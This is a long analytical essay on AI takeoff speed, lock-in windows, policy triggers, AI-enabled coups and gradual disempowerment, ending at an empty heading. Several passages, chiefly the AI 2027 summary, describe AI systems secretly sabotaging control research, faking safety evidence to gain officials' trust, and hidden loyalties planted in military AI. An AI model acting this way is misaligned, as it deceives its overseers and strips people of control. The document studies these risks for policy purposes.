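Governments that wait for AI to show up in economic statistics could respond even later. Kokotajlo argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could easily come before world output starts to grow faster, perhaps years before, though he accepts that it could come afterwards.

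One reason is cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and firms have to design new products and build factories. But a political faction might gain power with the help of a single very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. That is $365 million a year, too little to notice in a world economy worth more than $100 trillion. Kokotajlo also suggests that an AI with harmful goals might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked, at a time when many respected people already thought so, rather than defeat an army.

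Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but the Industrial Revolution, which greatly increased world output, began only around 1760. Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already unusual. Between 1500 and 1700, Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year, roughly twice the world rate. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example.

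Christiano's objection suggests that we could get earlier warning by measuring the places where change starts instead of the world as a whole. Kokotajlo thinks the share prices of AI companies would be a better indicator than world output, though still not a great one. For an AI-enforced constitution, a more useful measure would be the proportion of police and military decisions that AI makes without a person's approval. That proportion could rise from almost none to almost all while economic growth stayed at 3%.

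### When smooth change never sets off a response

Smooth progress is also dangerous, because there may never be an obvious moment to act. If capability doubles every 4 months, AI is only about 19% more capable each month than the month before. No single month looks like an emergency, but a window that lasts six doublings closes in 24 months. A jump too small to close the window might help by frightening a government into acting.

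Christiano expects people to be alarmed well before AI becomes incredibly powerful, but Yudkowsky doubts their alarm would lead to the right response. He pointed out in 2021 that COVID-19 came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a trigger point in advance. A government could commit, for example, to start work on rules for automated armies once AI reaches a certain level of capability. Then, as the window closed, officials would not have to argue about whether it was time to start.

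The trigger has to allow for slow reactions, late disclosure and sudden jumps. Suppose capability doubles every 4 months and the government needs 18 months to act. It must start no later than six months (1.5 doublings) after the window opens. If companies reveal new capabilities six months late, the trigger has to be set at the opening. If AI might also jump by three doublings, the trigger has to be set three doublings earlier, when AI is one-eighth as capable as it will be when the window opens. A trigger this early could cause false alarms, and companies would have good reason to lobby against it.

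Whether a trigger goes off can also depend on the test harness. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day recorded 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. A trigger set at 90% would have gone off only with the second harness.

If capability doubled every month, the same calculation would put the trigger 21 doublings before the opening, when AI had about one two-millionth of the relevant capability. Hardly anyone would take such an early trigger seriously. But if the legislature had already passed the rules, and officials needed only one month to put them into effect, the trigger could come four doublings before the opening. Late disclosure would then account for six of the remaining seven months of delay. If inspectors could see new models as soon as they worked, the trigger could come as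 late as two doublings after the opening.

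## Whether a fast takeoff puts the lasting decisions into a few months

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view, held by many people who expect superintelligent AI, that everything depends on whether developers can make it do what people intend. On this view, humanity permanently loses power if developers fail, and can use the AI to solve its other problems if they succeed. If that were right, a fast takeoff would put every decision that matters into the few months in which developers succeed or fail.

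A broader version of the argument also covers people who seize power with obedient AI. It has three premises:

1. AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months.
2. During those months, a person, company, government or AI system can use the new capability to gain control that nobody else can take back.
3. Whoever has that control then decides the later questions, such as what rights digital minds have and who owns other star systems.

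If all this is true, the window for deciding how to divide up the stars could close long before anyone reaches them, because an informed observer could already predict roughly what the winner would do.

Any of the three premises could be false even if the others were true. AI could improve within months while power stayed divided, or one group could win power and still leave the later questions open. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion only a 34% chance. The evidence on speed is mixed. In fewer than half the runs of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, three years' worth of AI progress happened in four months.

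### *AI 2027* month by month

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a detailed story in which control over the future depends on what happens in a few months. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times until they found the result plausible.

In the story, by March 2027 an American company called OpenBrain has AI that codes better than any person. By September it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any person and runs at about 50 times human thinking speed. OpenBrain now makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. DeepCent, a Chinese company, is two months behind.

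Tests then suggest that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging research into controlling AI. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The story has two endings, which depend on whether the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 (the "race" ending) or 6–4 to slow down and reassess (the "slowdown" ending), a difference of two members' votes.

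| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee keeps using Agent-4 | The committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain later shuts it down |
| November 2027 | The President rejects China's offer of a pause treaty, and OpenBrain gives its next AI, Agent-5, more autonomy | The President merges rival American AI projects into OpenBrain, and the committee decides who can change the AI's rules |
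| December 2027 | Senior politicians and generals start to rely on Agent-5 | The United States and China fail to agree on a slowdown |
| 2028 | Both countries' armed forces hand more control to AI | The President first tries to beat China, then accepts a treaty that the two countries' AI systems have negotiated |
| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone | A coup brings down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under American control |

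In the race ending, people have about three months to change course. By the end of December 2027 they have probably lost any chance of controlling their future, although the AI doesn't kill them until mid-2030. Agent-5 gains control without an army, by giving officials excellent advice, trading favours and producing convincing evidence that it is safe.

The slowdown ending fits the argument less well. Its main decisions span October 2027 to July 2028, and several questions remain open in 2029, including what rights digital minds should have and whether people may make unlimited copies of themselves.

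But a committee of only 10 to 20 executives and officials makes the early decisions, and it has to approve any change to the AI's rules. Its members discuss whether those rules should serve all humans or just Americans, but mostly put the question off. Voters don't choose a new president until November 2028, a year after the committee has formalised its power. When voters ask who controls the AI, the Vice President tells them that Congress would be too slow to control it.

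Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow C. S. Lewis's term "conditioners" for those who can shape all later generations as they please. The conditioners are AI systems in the race ending and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending. So even in the more hopeful ending, a few people gain control that others would find very hard to take back.

### How reliable the dates are

*AI 2027* is a scenario, and its dates are much less certain than its monthly timetable suggests. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague stories are more likely to come true, but that working out a specific one in detail is still valuable. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing.

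In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A government that needs 18 months to act could not act within ten weeks, but could act three times in five years.

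AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted for 2025. If everything in the AI 2027 scenario happened at that pace, the year of rapid progress would take about 18 months, and the October 2027 vote would move to about February 2029. The 2028 election would then come before the vote, so voters would have chosen the president whose officials sat on the committee.

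The grade only covers 2025, though, and progress has since sped up. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms by about January 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026. The figures are close but not quite comparable, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past and included improvements from all causes.

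### Seizing power with obedient AI

In the race ending, AI escapes its developers' control, but people could also take power with AI that obeys them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group could do this. A ruler with loyal AI would no longer need soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways a person or group could use AI to seize or keep power. A leader already in office could use automated forces to stay there. Insiders could hide instructions in the AI that runs the army. A company with very advanced AI might build an army from scratch.

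MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people using AI to seize power to become a danger before AI takeover does, because AI has an easier task when it helps willing people who already have some power. More advanced AI might not help anyone reverse the seizure, because the people who had seized power would control that AI too.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some powerful people fantasise about making the AI secretly loyal to them. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because researchers can now read the AI's reasoning and might notice a hidden loyalty. Committee members can also see each other's conversations with the AI. The scenario is fictional, but these obstacles are realistic, because a plotter needs accomplices until AI can replace them and has to hide the plan from anyone who can inspect the AI.

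How soon a coup becomes possible also depends on how much the army uses AI. If people still did most of its work, someone with superintelligent AI would have to persuade, bribe or threaten them. A country that automated its army slowly would therefore have more time to agree on safeguards, but might fall behind a foreign rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise one question to answer beforehand, namely what an AI should do if the president orders it to violate the constitution.

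### How an early window can settle a later one

Space settlement needs more industry than any other lasting question that a software explosion can't resolve by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that about ten billion galaxies are within reach, and that sending a one-kilogram probe to each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. Humanity would need millions of years to use that much energy at its present rate.

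A few months of software progress could still settle such questions if the winner of an early window later decided them. The more the later result depended on the earlier one, the more those months would settle.

Suppose a small group has a 50% chance of taking control during takeoff, and the resources of space later end up either in a few hands or widely shared. One way to measure the uncertainty about the result is variance, which equals p(1 − p) for an outcome with probability p. It is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

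| Chance that few people own space if a small group takes control | Chance that few people own space if no group does | Share of the uncertainty that disappears when the early window closes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% |
| 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% | 4% |

In the third row, a takeover makes narrow ownership three times as likely but leaves three-quarters of the uncertainty. The argument for concentration therefore holds only if the early winner decides the later questions almost completely.

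In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Even if the whole fall happened during takeoff, two-thirds of the variance would remain. But this is an average over possible futures, so the figure would be the same if takeoff had a one-in-three chance of settling everything and a two-in-three chance of settling nothing.

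### Dividing up the stars

The link between early and late windows is probably strongest for star systems. MacAskill thinks they may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups with the most power when settlement began would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled procedure could avoid both problems, but its designers might get it wrong, and an early winner could choose the designers.

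A treaty could also fix the division of space before the first settlers leave. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree in July 2028 on who gets which share, about two years before people start settling the solar system. They enforce the agreement with a jointly designed AI whose first duty is to uphold it, and with new chips that can run only that AI. Both countries then spend several months replacing their old chips.

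Slow physical technology therefore doesn't guarantee that a window stays open. People or AI systems can close it early if they can make promises that nobody can later break. But the treaty in the story divides space only between the two sides, and how to distribute the American share among people is still undecided in 2029.

A late decision could also undo the result of an early one. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if every running copy of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. A million digital voters, doubling every month, would number about eight billion after 13 months, roughly today's human population. An early winner who wanted to keep control would refuse to give digital beings votes, so this matters mainly if power is still divided when their voting rights are decided.

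### Why the decisions might be more spread out

Physical technology will probably lag behind software, but people disagree about by how long. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks what would happen to fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft once AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work.

People who expect a fast takeoff think these fields would change little while AI improved itself for some months. They expect the resulting AI to produce centuries' worth of new technology in months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI would have to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on before progress could accelerate so much. They expect the change to take years and outsiders to see signs of it earlier. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff and think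 AI would make research only modestly faster.

The lag spreads the decisions over a few more months at most on the fast view, but it could give other countries years to respond on the slow view. It also matters less if control doesn't require new machines, as in the race ending, where Agent-5 gains power by advising officials. MacAskill expects the world to develop the technologies most relevant to lock-in quickly, over years or decades.

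Several powers might also survive the takeoff, either because the leader's advantage was too small or because defence was easier than attack. No single group could then decide everything, but the lasting decisions could still be made within a short period. If every country could permanently defend what it had, the division of territory and resources at the end of the takeoff could last indefinitely.

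MacAskill accepts that a ruler who won might later share power or have a change of heart, but argues that the takeover would still have lasting effects. A dictator may well want to stay in power, and wouldn't have to listen to anyone who disagreed. He also thinks that people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator might even be able to design future citizens, most of whom would probably be AI, to support the regime.

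Suppose there is a 10% chance that one person's values shape the long-run future if nobody takes over, and a 30% chance that a dictator would give up power and return the world to its earlier situation. A takeover would still raise the chance that one person's values win from 10% to 73%. MacAskill's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that a possible change of heart makes a takeover unimportant. But a takeover wouldn't necessarily settle everything, because a 30% chance that the dictator gives up power still leaves important decisions for later.

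### Deals that have to come before anyone knows the winner

Some windows could close before the takeoff begins, including the one for a power-sharing deal between the United States and China. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the uncertainty about who will win the race to superintelligence a "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

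The window closes as the winner becomes clearer. Suppose, for example, that having four times the resources is only twice as good for each government. A government with a chance p of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share larger than p².

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share the follower would accept | Share left to bargain over |
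|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

A leader with an 80% chance of winning would still give up up to 36% of the resources to avoid the risk of losing. With a 99% chance, it would give up only 2%. The risk of war would give the leader another reason to make a deal, but that might not be enough. In the race ending, China offers major concessions in November 2027, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning.

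The same argument applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no person or small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose any restriction.

A deal also has to be enforceable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be very hard to make such promises credible, though AI could help. Governments are most willing to sign before they know who will win, but they may be able to check each other's compliance only after AI has improved. If AI that can verify a deal arrives three doublings before the winner becomes clear, governments have a year to agree when capability doubles every four months, and three months when it doubles every month. If that AI arrives after the winner becomes clear, there may never be a time when a deal is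 both attractive and enforceable.

Other windows close early because people lose their influence. AI researchers can refuse to work for a company or government that crosses certain lines, and a company that still needs them has to take that threat seriously. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could organise a union for this purpose, but they would have to do it soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI does the research.

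Governments are also setting rules now that could last into the takeoff. Norms about autonomous weapons could affect how many drones armies later build. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes. A new agreement could include the limit they propose on missions beyond the solar system. Diplomats might easily accept this limit today, when they would be giving up almost nothing. After a software explosion, accepting it might require the leading country to give up its chance to claim most of the stars within reach.

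## Whether a slow takeoff produces many smaller decision points

In a slow takeoff, lasting decisions might come as a series of smaller ones instead of all within a few months. The number of advances in AI could be the same, as long as people have enough time to settle an arrangement before the next advance disrupts it.

### How the same question comes up again

Suppose AI first writes police reports, then plans patrols, then directs officers, and finally replaces most of them. Each step comes three doublings of capability after the previous one, and a legislature needs 18 months to respond to each.

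If capability doubles every 12 months, the steps come three years apart. The legislature passes a rule about reports, and the police work under it for 18 months before AI starts planning patrols. The old rule no longer fits, so the legislature returns to the question with some experience of what went wrong, and it makes four decisions in all. If capability doubles every month, the last step comes nine months after the first, when the legislature is halfway through its first response. By the time it makes its only decision, the police force has already replaced most of its officers.

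More people can also take part in a slow takeoff. Writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that a company that developed AGI commercially would probably license copies to others, and that a slow takeoff could give its competitors time to catch up. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (2026), Nagar and Eaves expect slow growth in capabilities and wide use of AI to give governments time to adapt and to learn from the leading countries. They expect institutions around the world to diverge much more if capabilities grow quickly and stay in a few countries.

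AI has been compared to the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population in the 1300s and made labour scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger. In Western Europe the growing power of workers weakened feudalism. The same shock led to different arrangements, and a bad decision in one region didn't bind the other. But a bad decision could still last a very long time where it was made, as Russia didn't abolish serfdom until 1861.

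### Ten small risks and one large one

A slow takeoff can be riskier overall even if each of its decision points is safer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fast takeoff has one window with a 30% chance of a bad lock-in, and a slow takeoff has ten windows with a 5% chance each. If the ten windows are independent, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance of at least one bad lock-in is therefore about 40%, compared with 30% for the single window.

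| Assumption about the ten windows | Chance of at least one bad lock-in |
|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 40% |
| Independent, 3.5% each | 30% |
| Independent, 5% each, but people repair half the errors before they harden | 22% |
| Partly linked, 5% each on average | 26% |
| All ten stand or fall together, 5% | 5% |

The partly linked case assumes a 10% chance that a country's institutions are weak. The risk in every window is 32% if they are weak and 2% otherwise. The average is still 5%, but bad outcomes cluster in the countries with weak institutions. Countries that learn from each other also link their outcomes, because ten governments that copy the same rule may all get it right or all get it wrong.

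Links between windows don't reduce the average number of bad lock-ins, which is 0.5 whether the ten windows are independent or all have the same outcome. But the chance that all ten end in bad lock-ins is 5% when they share the same outcome, as in the last row, and about one in ten trillion when they are independent.

Whether 5% is better than 40% depends on how much harm one bad lock-in does. If each window settles a tenth of what matters, the expected loss is 5% in both cases, compared with 30% for a single window that settles everything. If one bad lock-in is enough to ruin the future, 40% is the relevant figure. The argument that slow takeoffs are safer is therefore strongest if each decision has smaller consequences as well as a lower risk.

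One bad lock-in can also make the next more likely. If the first raises the risk in each later window from 5% to 50%, the chance of at least one stays at 40%, but the average number rises from 0.5 to 1.4.

Takeoff speed most directly affects how long people have to undo a bad arrangement. Suppose they have a 20% chance of undoing it each year, and it locks in six doublings after they make it. The number of windows and the risk of an error in each stay the same whatever the takeoff speed.

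| Doubling time | Time for repair | Share of errors people repair | Chance of at least one bad lock-in in ten windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 years | 74% | 12% |
| 4 months | 2 years | 36% | 28% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 11% | 37% |

Reopening a question lets people repair a bad arrangement or spoil a good one. Suppose the same question comes up ten times. Each time, a good arrangement has a 5% chance of being replaced by a bad one, and a bad one has a 50% chance of being replaced by a good one. Starting from a good arrangement, the chance of having a bad one after ten rounds is 9%. If bad arrangements are replaced only 5% of the time, the chance is 33%. If they are never replaced, it is 40%, the same as for ten independent windows without repair.

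### Time for research, awareness and rivals

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give reasons to expect each decision to go better in a slow takeoff. Safety researchers don't yet know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. If they had years to study AI of roughly human ability, their work could be several times more valuable.

Concern about AI would also spread during a slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine public support at least as strong as support for action on climate change, leading to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. A slow takeoff also leaves more time for research that has to happen in sequence.

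The figure of hundreds is a guess, and the climate comparison shows one of its weaknesses. Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and global carbon dioxide emissions have risen in most years since. Awareness of a problem leads to research funding more easily than to agreement on costly rules, and many lock-in windows require agreement.

Their other reason is that power would probably remain spread among several groups. In the short term, this would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now. It would also make the world less vulnerable to a failure in any one AI, including an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn against people. But they don't think a world with many powerful AI developers is clearly better overall.

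AI modelled closely on the brain might be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design. It might also be worse at improving itself, and because Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour a slow takeoff, they suggest that this could be a reason to prefer it. In the repair example above, lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 12 would be worth it as long as the less transparent design didn't raise the risk in each window from 5% to more than about 12%.

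Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra makes a similar case for delay. She would welcome a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before having to deal with technology from 2200. But a government that takes 18 months to act could make only about one round of decisions in that time, so a takeoff that Cotra would call slow might still leave little time for trial and error.

### If AI takes decades to spread

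Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the changes to take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to transform economies.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, not when a company develops it. A company first has to turn a model into a useful product. Users then have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Each stage gives people a chance to influence the result, so Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about how fast capabilities grow.

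They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by AI standards, but they show that people can have access to a capability for some time without using it much.

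If AI takes 30 years to spread, ordinary politics will keep reopening the questions it raises. The United States will hold 15 congressional elections and seven or eight presidential elections in that time, compared with just one presidential election during a four-year takeoff. Courts will also hear new cases, contracts will expire, and voters will be able to compare their country's rules with those elsewhere.

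Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use this time to build resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody predicted. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

Several safeguards protect a decision better when they fail independently. Suppose a bad rule has to get past a court, a legislature and the press, and each fails to stop it 40% of the time. If they fail independently, the rule gets through 6.4% of the time. If all three rely on advice from the same faulty AI, they might fail together, and the rule would get through 40% of the time.

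The slow institutions that delay the spread of AI can also delay the correction of mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks have become obvious.

If nobody acts, existing laws determine the outcome by default. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. American social media platforms originally removed deepfakes that people reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright law required removal. Having plenty of time didn't ensure that anyone made a deliberate decision about privacy.

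Some windows, such as one that closes when an army automates, don't depend on how fast the whole economy adopts AI. Friendship and family life could also change well before most workplaces do. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers.

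They reject the idea that self-improving AI would quickly escape these limits, because better software can't remove obstacles such as regulation. But they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. When they wrote the guide, they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's 2026 report on Anthropic makes that view harder to believe but doesn't disprove it.

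### How small losses of influence could add up

A slow takeoff might also produce its own lock-in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden leap in AI or any AI system trying to take power.

Their argument starts with why economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well today. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need their work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators can't ignore everyone.

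If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that don't. Workers stop learning skills that AI will soon have, which gives employers another reason to use AI. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals automate their offices and armies. Everyone responds to ordinary incentives, and no single step looks decisive.

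Suppose labour's share of income starts at 60% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. After the first year it is 57%, which might cause some concern but would not look like the end of human influence. It is about 22% after 20 years and 6% after 45, yet an observer could not identify the year in which workers lost their power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that although governments might correct the economy, and voters might correct governments, influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

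A remedy can also move the problem from the economy to government. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they then depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. This resembles the example in which one bad outcome makes later ones more likely, so treating the economy, culture and government as independent windows would make a slow takeoff look safer than it is.

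People might not notice that they are losing influence, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people live comfortably but have little influence, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and materials. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Subramanyam Sahoo, 2026) adds that visible emergencies take up governments' attention while slower losses continue. In this scenario, elections still take place, but representatives only approve what AI recommends.

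The process could begin while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first compete against teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want before AI does it alone.

A slow takeoff could also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how less severe disruptions could weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A slow takeoff might therefore have many small windows followed by a very short one, when the society is least able to respond.

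### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people are onlookers in such scenarios, which describe how each loss of influence leads to the next but leave out the protests, political movements and conflicts that could interrupt the process. In 2023, for instance, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules protecting screenwriters from AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

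Jedlička's historical examples make resistance seem likely, but they are weaker evidence that it would work. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects of such resistance were often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs or investments depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it.

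Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help a government predict and suppress unrest. This argument answers Jedlička only once AI does much of the work of the police and army. Before then, officers can refuse orders and strikes can stop production, so resistance is most likely to succeed during this limited period.

Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. If one country's arrangement failed, others could provide a working alternative.

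Competition makes this less reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that protect human influence by using less AI will fall behind economically, so the most powerful countries will be those whose people have the least influence. The slower, rarer economic routes to dominance in Sytsma's model could lead to that result.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises the opposite objection, that Kulveit and colleagues may be too optimistic about how capable societies are at the start. Their proposals depend on societies that can still recognise a problem and agree on a response. If people have already lost some of that ability, they may have fewer real chances to correct a mistake than they have elections, even in a long takeoff.

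I find the account of incentives more convincing than the claim that the result would be permanent. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

### What would make a small window final

Sunk costs are one obstacle to reversing a decision. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which is expensive to change once companies have built tracks, engines and stations to fit it. Britain had two rival gauges until Parliament chose a standard in 1846. The United States once had more than twenty, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one become standard.

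But expensive changes are still possible. In 1886, railways in the American South converted thousands of miles of track to a new gauge in about two days. Sunk costs alone are therefore unlikely to lock in an arrangement for centuries. They matter more if they delay a change until something else makes it impossible.

A slow takeoff could make dependence on AI hard to reverse. Suppose a country stops training judges because AI decides most cases, and a judge's career lasts 40 years. If the existing judges' ages are evenly spread, about 92% of them are still working after three years, but only 25% after 30 years. Eventually, nobody would have the experience to take the work back or teach others to do it. A fast takeoff would at least leave many people who remembered how to run things without AI.

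Early choices can also persist in the AI systems themselves. Jedlička suggests that decisions about training data and rules of behaviour may pass from one generation of models to the next. If a government replaced every system it uses, the replacements might still have the same bias.

Loss of bargaining power seems the most serious of these obstacles, because people need bargaining power to overcome the others. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, argues that governments must pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It compares future governments to those of countries that depend mainly on oil revenue, such as Saudi Arabia and Oman.

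The paper overstates when it claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. Those countries are better evidence that a government can provide for its citizens while giving them little say. A tax on AI could therefore prevent poverty without preserving people's influence, and a later government might repeal the tax once citizens could no longer object effectively.

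The timing of this loss changes the repeated-risk calculation. Suppose each of ten windows has a 5% chance of an error, and people can repair 90% of errors in the first window, 80% in the second, and so on down to none in the tenth. The total risk of at least one unrepaired error is then 24%. The risk is 7% over the first five windows and 18% over the last five.

This still assumes that good decisions stay in place. A small group could use each window to gain more control over the next, as a ruler does when approaching lock-in escape velocity. A law that protects strikes and elections might pass in the third window, when people can still repair 70% of errors, but it would have to survive seven more windows while its defenders grew weaker.

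## How quickly institutions respond, and what slowing AI would change

Most of the calculations so far are based on a government that takes 18 months to react. Actual reaction times range from days, for a company pausing its own training, to more than five years for the European Union's AI law. When an institution needs more time to react than a window allows, people can try to speed up the institution or slow down AI.

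### Reaction times since the 1960s

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Legislators agreed on its content in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applicants, will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. The problem also changed while the Act was being written. The Commission's draft had no section on general-purpose models, but ChatGPT came out 19 months later and legislators had to add one.

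Other institutions have moved faster. California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect about a year later, in January 2026. The Outer Space Treaty, which stops countries from claiming the Moon or planets as territory, entered into force 16 months after the American and Soviet drafts of June 1966.

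| Response | Clock starts | Takes effect | Reaction time | Shortest doubling time at which it fits in a six-doubling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 79 or 87 months | 13.2 or 14.5 months |
| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | 10.5 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | October 1967 | 16 months | 2.7 months |
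| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| White House accord with AI companies | July 2026 | September 2026 | 2.5 months | 12.5 days |

The last column assumes that work begins on the day the window opens. If AI capability doubles every four months, a law like California's or a treaty like the Outer Space Treaty would fit within the window, but the EU AI Act's enforcement powers would take effect more than three years after it closed.

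The starting dates are debatable. California's law took 12 months, or 23 counting from the introduction of a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The United Nations had already agreed on principles for outer space in 1963, and the treaty took ten years counting from the first satellite in 1957. An assumption of 18 months is therefore reasonable for a government that already knows roughly what it wants, but optimistic for one that doesn't.

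Institutions also choose some of their delays. Two of the EU AI Act's five years were a transition period to let companies and regulators prepare. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and the change took only eight months to become law. Legislators had a deadline in August 2026, and most companies wanted the delay.

A law can also take effect long before it changes anything. China adopted rules against deepfakes in 2022, well ahead of most countries, but Nagar and Eaves note that the authorities often applied them poorly.

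### The faster responses of 2026

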